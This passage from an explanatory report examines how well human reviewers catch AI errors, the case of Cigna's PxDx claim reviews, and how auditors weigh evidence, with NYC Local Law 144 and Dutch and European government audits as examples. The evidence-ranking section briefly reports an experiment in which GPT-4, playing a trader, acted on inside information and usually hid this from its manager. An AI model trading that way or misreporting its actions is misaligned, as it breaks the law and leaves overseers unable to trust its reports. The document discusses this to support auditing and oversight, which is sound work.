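Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These questions test logical reasoning about short texts. They divided 80 people into four groups and chose questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on exactly 60 percent of them. In the table, an error counts as caught only if the participant also found the right answer.

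| What participants saw | AI errors caught | Correct advice overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and its probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

Three of the four groups did worse than if they had accepted every answer. The fourth group, who read the AI's own explanation, did 12.5 percentage points better than if they had accepted every answer, because they caught more of the AI's errors than the other groups and overturned much less of its correct advice. They still missed more than half of the errors. In a separate experiment with 100 people on the visual puzzles, the group given the same kind of explanation caught the smallest share of errors, 16.2 percent, although the differences between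 the groups could have been due to chance.

The contrast may arise because readers can check a verbal argument step by step against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. Predictions about a student or a stranger's income are harder still, since no argument can settle whether a particular student will pass, for example. But ease of checking cannot be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations of the LSAT questions could also be checked and helped much less. The exact size of the advantage is also uncertain, because each group had only 20 people.

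Earlier work supports the idea that the effort of checking matters. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made the answer easier to verify. On easier mazes, explanations made little difference because people could check the answer about as easily without them. Raees and Papangelis add that people rely less blindly on AI when a correct decision is worth a lot to them.

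Changing the procedure can also help. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and "cognitive forcing" among the successful methods. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept the advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. In the studies they reviewed, common explanations that list influential inputs or show similar past cases had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty.

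These results suggest that an explanation should give the loan officer something to check. She can ask the applicant about the card account behind the two missed payments, but knowing that they lowered the score by 60 points gives her little to check.

It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to professional reviewers. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies, of which 20 used novices, often recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether approving a loan was right, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

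### How reviewers change with experience

Most participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment finished within 20 minutes, but an officer may use the same system for years. She might learn where it makes mistakes, stop checking it, or tire of its warnings and ignore them. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for such changes. They recommend measuring four effects separately.

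Suppose a bank runs a ten-week trial, and in the last week its officers reach these levels of accuracy:

| Officers' experience | Accuracy in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never saw the system's advice | 80% |
| See the advice for the first time in week 10 | 88% |
| Have seen it in all ten weeks | 84% |
| Saw it for nine weeks, then lost access | 77% |

The immediate effect is the difference between first-time users and officers who have never had the advice, 88 − 80 = +8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, 84 − 88 = −4 points. These add up to the global effect of +4 points, the difference between always and never having the advice. The skilling effect is the difference between officers who have lost access and those who never had it, 77 − 80 = −3 points, which suggests that the officers have become worse at deciding alone.

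An ordinary trial that compared only the first and third groups would show a benefit of 4 points, but not that the benefit had halved with use or that the bank would be worse off than before if the system failed. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training when an initial benefit fades, or offering advice only where it is most likely to help. If advice does harm at first and helps later, officers should practise before they use it on real cases.

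The effects alone do not show why a benefit fades, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users. The bank's logs would also help. Officers who catch fewer of the system's errors than they did at the start have probably begun to trust it too much, while those who overturn more of its correct advice may have started to ignore it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. The organisers randomly assign some people to have the advice throughout and others never to have it. The rest either start without it and gain access at different times, or start with it and lose access at different times. A trial with five periods needs ten groups. Many existing trials instead randomise whether the advice is shown on each case. This can bias the result, because someone who sees advice on half of her cases may not develop the same habits as someone who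 sees it on all of them.

The proposed design needs more people than a simple comparison to measure the global effect equally well, so a small lender may be unable to use it. Wang and Baiocchi support it with mathematics and simulations but have not yet tried it in a workplace. They also assume that one participant's exposure to the advice does not influence another's decisions, which would not hold if officers talked to each other about the system. The framework also covers only systems that stay the same during the trial, which excludes many hosted language models.

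### Reviews that may be a formality

Some organisations face the more basic objection that their reviewers do not review at all. The best-known example is PxDx, a program the American health insurer Cigna used to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match the company's coverage rules went to its doctors for sign-off. The widely repeated figure of 1.2 seconds of review per claim comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation that drew on internal documents and former executives. One former company doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

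NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) summarises reporting that Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), a single medical director was said to have rejected 60,000 claims in one month, which would have taken 20 hours at that average. Such a low average suggests that doctors approved denials in batches, since nobody can open and read a file in 1.2 seconds.

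In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says the evidence will show that this figure is inaccurate. The company says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approved a denial, and could work efficiently because the policy already stated when a service was necessary. The patients suing Cigna say the doctors rubber-stamped the program's results, although the company had promised that physicians would decide what was medically necessary.

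On 31 March 2025 a federal court in California let the patients pursue a claim that Cigna breached its duties to members of its health plans and another under California's unfair competition law. The court dismissed their claim for the benefits themselves. Courthouse News reported that it also dismissed the claims of three patients whose cases PxDx had not evaluated. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so the ruling does not confirm the 1.2-second figure.

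The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August shows that another patient had dropped out, leaving two named plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked the court for until March 2027 to argue whether the two patients may represent everyone affected. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

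Even if the reported average review time is right, it would not show that the denials were wrong, because a program can apply a simple coverage rule correctly without a doctor's help. Axios reports that around 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. Some of these reversals may reflect new information, since Cigna says that its doctors reverse a denial when an appeal supplies evidence that the service was necessary. The review time bears instead on whether Cigna could truthfully say that a doctor had assessed each claim. Logs of whether the doctors opened the files would be better evidence of this than an average.

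European courts have examined nominal human review under the GDPR. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation of the automated decisions. In the Ola case, the court also treated the firm's fraud scores for drivers as automated decision-making.

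The Amsterdam rulings came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment and show that a case can depend heavily on evidence of what reviewers did. A bank in Uber's position would need to show how long its officers spent on each file, what they looked at, what authority they had and how often they disagreed with the system. A low override rate would not prove that they were deferring to the system, because officers who check an accurate system carefully will also agree with it most of the time. The bank could get clearer evidence by adding test cases with known errors to the officers' queue and counting how many they catch.

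### Doubts about human review and the case for keeping it

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that having a person in the process is much of a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important. On this view, a bank's leaders should answer for its lending system's results whether or not an officer confirmed each refusal.

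In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift the blame for errors from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it. He proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

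The experiments support much of this criticism, but they do not show that review is useless. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better at the task than the AI. The participants in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment had little to contribute, since those working without AI solved only 24.6 percent of the puzzles. A loan officer may be worse than the system at predicting default from combinations of debt and income, but she can get information it lacks. She can call the applicant, read a new employment contract or discover that two missed payments belong to someone else. She has no such advantage if the review shows her only the three inputs the formula uses.

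An organisation can also use overrides to find where its system fails. If a bank's loan officers keep reversing the model's refusals of self-employed applicants, and those applicants repay, the bank has found a fault in its model. Without reviewers, it would have refused them all and not learned that they would repay.

There is therefore a stronger case for fewer and better reviews. Officers who spend nine minutes on every application could instead spend 90 minutes on one in ten. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 percent if the AI's answer had stood whenever it was clearly more probable than the next best, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy was 60 percent for the AI alone and 60.5 percent for people who saw its probabilities in every case. The 69.5 percent figure was calculated from existing answers, and nobody has yet tested the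 procedure in practice.

Choosing cases by the system's uncertainty, however, misses errors that the system makes with confidence. The applicant's score of 405 was well below the threshold of 450, and nothing in the calculation suggested that the record of her missed payments was false. A bank that reviewed only scores close to 450 would have refused her without anyone looking at her file. Banks should therefore also review a random sample of clear refusals and every case in which an applicant disputes the data.

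## How auditors weigh evidence and what audits have found

An auditor can test a bank's claim that a loan officer examines every recommended refusal. She first has to decide what counts as examining a file, what evidence would show it, and how far she can rely on evidence that the bank itself produced.

### From a claim to a verdict

A claim has to be specific enough to turn out false. A bank's claim that "we lend responsibly" is too vague to test, but "an officer opens the applicant's documents before confirming a refusal" can be checked. The criterion is the standard that the bank must meet, such as a policy that allows exceptions in at most 5 percent of cases. The test is the procedure for checking whether the bank meets it. For this claim, the auditor might draw 300 refusals at random and check the logs to see whether an officer opened the documents before confirming each one. The log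 entries are the evidence, and the verdict states whether they show that the bank met the criterion.

Suppose officers opened the documents in 276 cases and did not open them in 18, and the bank has lost the logs for the other six. The exception rate is 6 percent if officers opened the documents in all six, and 8 percent if they opened them in none. The bank fails the 5 percent criterion either way. If its policy allowed 7 percent, the verdict would depend on the missing logs. The auditor should then report that she cannot reach a verdict, because counting the missing cases as passes would reward the bank for losing its records.

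The auditor should also claim only what her test supports. She checked whether officers opened the documents, so she cannot conclude that they read them.

### Independence and access

The auditors with the best access to evidence are often the least independent. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while outsiders may lack critical data. A bank's internal auditors, for example, can open its case system and question its loan officers, but they work for the management that bought the software. An outside firm is more independent, but the bank pays its fee and the contract limits what it can access. Journalists and academics don't rely on the bank for money or access, but they can usually use only the evidence they collect in public.

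A regulator or public audit office can be independent and also have the legal power to demand records. How much that helps depends on the law and on whether the office uses its powers.

Even with the deployer's full cooperation, an auditor may be unable to examine the system directly. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring software, points out that most employers lease their tools from vendors, so neither the employer nor the auditor it hires typically has direct access to the model's inner workings and training data.

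The table shows what an auditor of the loan system could learn from each kind of access.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the bank publishes what the law requires and whether its statements are consistent | Whether the statements are true |
| Queries with invented applications | How the system responds today, for example when only the applicant's debt ratio changes | Which data and version the bank used in past cases |
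| Logs and decision records | What happened in past cases, and error rates where the right answers are known | Decisions that nobody logged |
| Internal documents and staff | Who approved the system, for what purpose, and how people say they use it | Whether the system behaves as they believe |
| The model, its code and its training data | Which inputs the model can use and how it combines them | What the officers do with its output |

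These kinds of access complement each other. With only the loan formula, an auditor could calculate any applicant's score but could not discover that two missed payments on the applicant's record were someone else's. An auditor with only the logs could see that officers confirmed nearly every refusal, but might need to interview the officers to learn that their manager discouraged overrides.

Auditors who query a system need to do an additional check, because the provider may give them a test copy that differs from the live system. They can enter the inputs from a sample of logged decisions and see whether the copy returns the logged scores.

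### Ranking the evidence

Financial auditors trust a bank's confirmation of a company's balance more than the company's own statement. Ren and colleagues apply the same principle to trading agents and rank evidence in five levels. The table lists the levels from weakest to strongest and gives an equivalent of each for the loan refusal.

| Level | Evidence about a trading agent | Equivalent for the loan |
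|---|---|---|
| Management representation | The agent's stated reasoning and confidence | The officer's note that she found no grounds to depart from the recommendation |
| Internal records | Logs of orders, tool calls and memory | The case system's entry showing when she opened the file |
| Re-performance and stress testing | A rerun with the same or altered inputs | The auditor's own calculation of the score of 405 |
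| Model inspection | Measurements taken inside the model | The weight of −40 in the formula |
| External confirmation | Records from a broker or exchange | The card company's record of whose payments were late |

The rank depends on the evidence's source, support and integrity. Source is whether someone declared a fact, observed it or inferred it. Support is whether the evidence rests on observation alone, on a check against a rule, or on a test in which someone changed something and watched the effect. Integrity depends on who could have altered the evidence. The agent's own account ranks last because the agent controls it, and it may be false. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 play a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs the model traded on the information, and it usually hid this from its manager.

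The same reasoning can lower the rank of a log. Ren and colleagues treat a record that the agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed it is, and hold that a trace someone could edit undetected can count as no more than an internal record. Hash chains and outside copies therefore let an auditor put more weight on a log even if nobody has tampered with it.

One decision record can contain evidence of several ranks. In Ren and colleagues' fictional share trade, the agent's reason for ordering 1,000 shares is supported only by its own statement. The desk head's approval is an internal record, and the broker's confirmation that 800 shares were traded is external. An auditor could accept the number of shares traded and still doubt the agent's reason for the order.

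Highly ranked evidence can still be irrelevant or wrong. The broker cannot confirm why the agent bought the shares. In the loan example, the credit agency is an outside source, but if it has mixed up two women with the same name, its confirmation will repeat the mistake. The auditor would have to ask the card company, which knows whose account it was. She should look for a source that is independent of both the bank and the suspected error.

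External confirmation was the rarest kind of evidence in the research that Ren and colleagues reviewed. Re-performance was the most common, mostly in tests of the data that agents received. Only two of the studies addressed audits, incident reviews or examinations by supervisors, so their ranking has had little practical testing in the field they designed it for.

### From a checklist to a grade

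Auditors need a way to combine evidence about dozens of matters. In *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) proposed a scorecard with 56 criteria, drawn from a literature review and refined with an expert focus group. They arranged the criteria in a grid whose rows are data, model, code and the system as a whole, and whose columns are development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. The grid makes an auditor who tests the model thoroughly less likely to overlook the data or the people around it.

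Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University went further by specifying whom to question and how to reach an overall grade. They call their method "assurance" rather than "audit". In their usage, an audit looks for failures in a system's results, mostly after deployment. Assurance also examines how the organisation built and runs the system, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to improve it. Other writers use "audit" for both.

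The assessor begins by identifying the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. She interviews them about every stage, from the case for using AI to monitoring after launch. She uses a chart of each role's responsibilities to decide whom to press about each stage. She also collects the data, code, models and documentation.

She then grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the process and once for its outcome. One topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and industry-leading if the team considered this and obtained agreement on how the system will fit in or how the work will change. The process and outcome grades can differ because a team may plan carefully and still build something that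 does not fit.

The final report gives the whole system one of four verdicts:

1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but evidence of best practice is lacking.
4. The system meets best practice.

Separating the first two verdicts lets auditors deny the benefit of the doubt to an organisation that withholds evidence without accusing it of unproven failures.

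Two members of the research team tried the method on two systems. The first system tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The second was meant to help allocate housing assistance, and a public agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They also asked six outside experts for their views after a ten-minute presentation.

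The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model's accuracy would have missed. A leader at the private firm said the tagging tool came about because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. A designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people but could not get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge had left with earlier staff.

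These results show that the questions can draw out useful information, but Kim and colleagues tested only part of the method. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, and they did not interview affected people. An assessor who had only interviews would probably have to give the first verdict, inadequate access. The researchers also used what they learned from the tagging tool to design the grading scheme, so that trial did not test the scheme independently. Three experts warned that assessors might make errors, such as judging inconsistently.

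It is also unclear who would agree to such an assessment. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The research received funding from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC. Firms like PwC could sell these assessments, which is a reason for people with no stake in the market to run further trials.

### What New York's bias audits measure

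New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner of the department that enforces the law, told city councillors that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates that they use such a tool.

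The central measure is the impact ratio:

Selection rate = people in a group whom the tool selects ÷ people in that group whom it assesses

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women and selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must report ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

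American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the city's law, although it may face a claim under other laws.

The ratio describes groups, so it cannot show whether the tool treated a particular person correctly. In the example, it would still be 0.8 if the tool had selected the 40 least qualified women. None of the 60 women it rejected could tell from the audit whether the tool had misread her CV. A tool that selected people at random would also tend to have ratios close to 1, even though it would be useless.

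For tools that give scores, the median can also be the wrong cutoff to check. An employer might interview only the top 5 percent of candidates. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while very few women reached the top 5 percent, and the required audit would not detect this.

### Missing and unsuitable data

The law's rules specify what an audit must report, but Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. To examine the resulting audits, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 44 reports, which contained 116 audits published by early November 2024.

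Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter by assuming that everyone whose details were missing belonged to the same group. If x people are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

selected ÷ (assessed + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (assessed + x)

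Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 25 people of unknown sex, all of whom were in fact women. If the tool rejected all 25, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio would be 0.64. If it selected all 25, their rate would be 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52, which is above the men's 0.5, so their impact ratio would be 1. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with women being clearly disadvantaged or not disadvantaged at all.

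In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28 percent when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. Both figures show that a ratio can be badly misleading when it leaves out the missing applicants, though neither measures how many tools actually disadvantaged a group.

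Some audits used data with little connection to real hiring. The law permits test data when there is too little historical data, and 16 percent of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit provides no information about the tool, since random scores should be similar for every group.

Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool the records of several employers that use the same product. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions, and readers usually could not tell how many were included. In 86 percent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. More than half of the audits reported at least one impact ratio above 1. The law defines the ratio relative to the highest selection rate,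 so it cannot exceed 1, but these auditors had compared groups with something else.

People still drew broad conclusions despite these weaknesses. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when details were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The researchers recommend a central public archive, standard formats, version numbers for the tools, and a ban on overwriting old audits.

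### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues studied the law from a job seeker's position. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They looked for the published audit and the notice telling candidates that the employer uses an automated tool. The students' search, checks by the researchers and a survey of the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total.

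About 95 percent of the employers had no audit that the public could find, but this does not show that they broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, such as those whose score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one claims to give the score less weight, and an outsider cannot check that claim. An employer might also use no such tool, or have published its audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can confirm that some employers complied but cannot establish that any of the others did not.

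Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

The published results may also be unrepresentative. Of 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a related study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise against publishing, since a low ratio could be used in a discrimination case and the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

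In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which looks less favourable. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8. Neither collection includes audits that employers kept private.

### Checking the regulator's checks

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit. Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on DCI Consulting's blog. DCI carries out Local Law 144 audits, so stricter enforcement could bring it business.

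The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, examined policies and complaint data, and placed test calls to the city's hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department could not treat the small number of complaints as evidence that employers were complying, because hotline calls were not reaching it.

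The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and publication. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

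The 17 issues are potential violations until someone investigates them, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so this comparison does not cover employers that published none. Still, it shows that two reviewers can reach very different results from the same documents, which is a good reason to require a written procedure.

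The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of bias audits, and interviews or demonstrations of the tools. But it said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and declined to investigate all the potential violations, study why complaints were so rare, or create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

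Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could look for unpublished audits without a new law. The department's refusal leaves the gap the students found largely unchanged.

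### Audits of governments' own systems

The Comptroller has also examined how New York City governs the AI that its agencies use. A 2023 audit covered several agencies, including the police and the children's services agency, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up published on 27 August 2026 found all three of the audit's recommendations only partially implemented. The city had still not completed its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias.

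The city had done plenty in between. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes a 37-action plan that the office published in October 2023. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) credits the city with definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI, a steering committee and the beginnings of a risk assessment process. But some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

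The city therefore still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools, although it said its latest annual list contained a record number. Without a complete inventory, an auditor cannot draw a representative sample, and an agency can hide a risky tool by not reporting it. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. According to City & State, the city had budgeted for six positions by late August but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

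The Netherlands Court of Audit examined individual systems more closely in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It selected nine algorithms then in use, based on their risk and their effect on citizens and businesses, and assessed each against a framework it had developed in 2021. The office had created the framework in consultation with public bodies because the government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms.

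Three of the nine algorithms met every requirement. They are used to assess drivers' medical fitness, match traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and check benefit payments (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The medical fitness system makes some decisions automatically on a sensitive matter, which suggests that nontrivial uses can also pass.

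Among the six that failed, the police system for predicting where and when incidents would occur had no check for bias. The National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Both the office and the migration directorate had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. In such cases, the auditors' finding is that evidence is missing. They could show that the police had no grounds for saying their system was fair without proving that it was biased.

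Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This weakens the audit evidence as well as security, because an auditor can put little trust in a record if nobody knows who could have changed it. The published findings cover such controls and risks but do not include how many people received a wrong decision.

The minister responsible for digitisation acted immediately and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The audit office found the responses of the police and the migration service worrying because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm for care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

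A later survey suggests the wider problem persisted. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the audit office counted 433 AI systems the government was using or had tested, and that about half had not been properly assessed for dangers. Only 5 percent appeared in the official register of algorithms. The survey covered far more systems than the 2022 audit but did not repeat its tests, so it cannot show whether the six organisations fixed their faults.

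The broadest of these exercises, EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), examined whole governments. EUROSAI is the European organisation of national audit offices, and offices from 12 countries, including France, Italy, Poland and Israel, worked together on the audit from May 2024 to December 2025. They chose nine topics by vote, including strategy, budgets, security, data and staff, and covered them with more than 92 questions.

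The offices mainly assessed readiness, asking whether a country had a strategy or guidelines rather than whether an agency had correctly refused someone a benefit. Every country had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget, and all were short of AI experts. Many reported that AI had made government work more productive, but they did not consistently monitor their projects and often measured efficiency more closely than service quality or risk.

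The evidence was limited because some audit offices could not get answers to every question, and countries defined and measured things differently. Yes-or-no answers about whether a policy exists are also weak evidence of whether staff follow it. The report recommends clearer accountability, better traceability and, where appropriate, checks before deployment. According to the report, audit offices also need the skills and tools to examine AI systems, which they will increasingly encounter in the bodies they audit.
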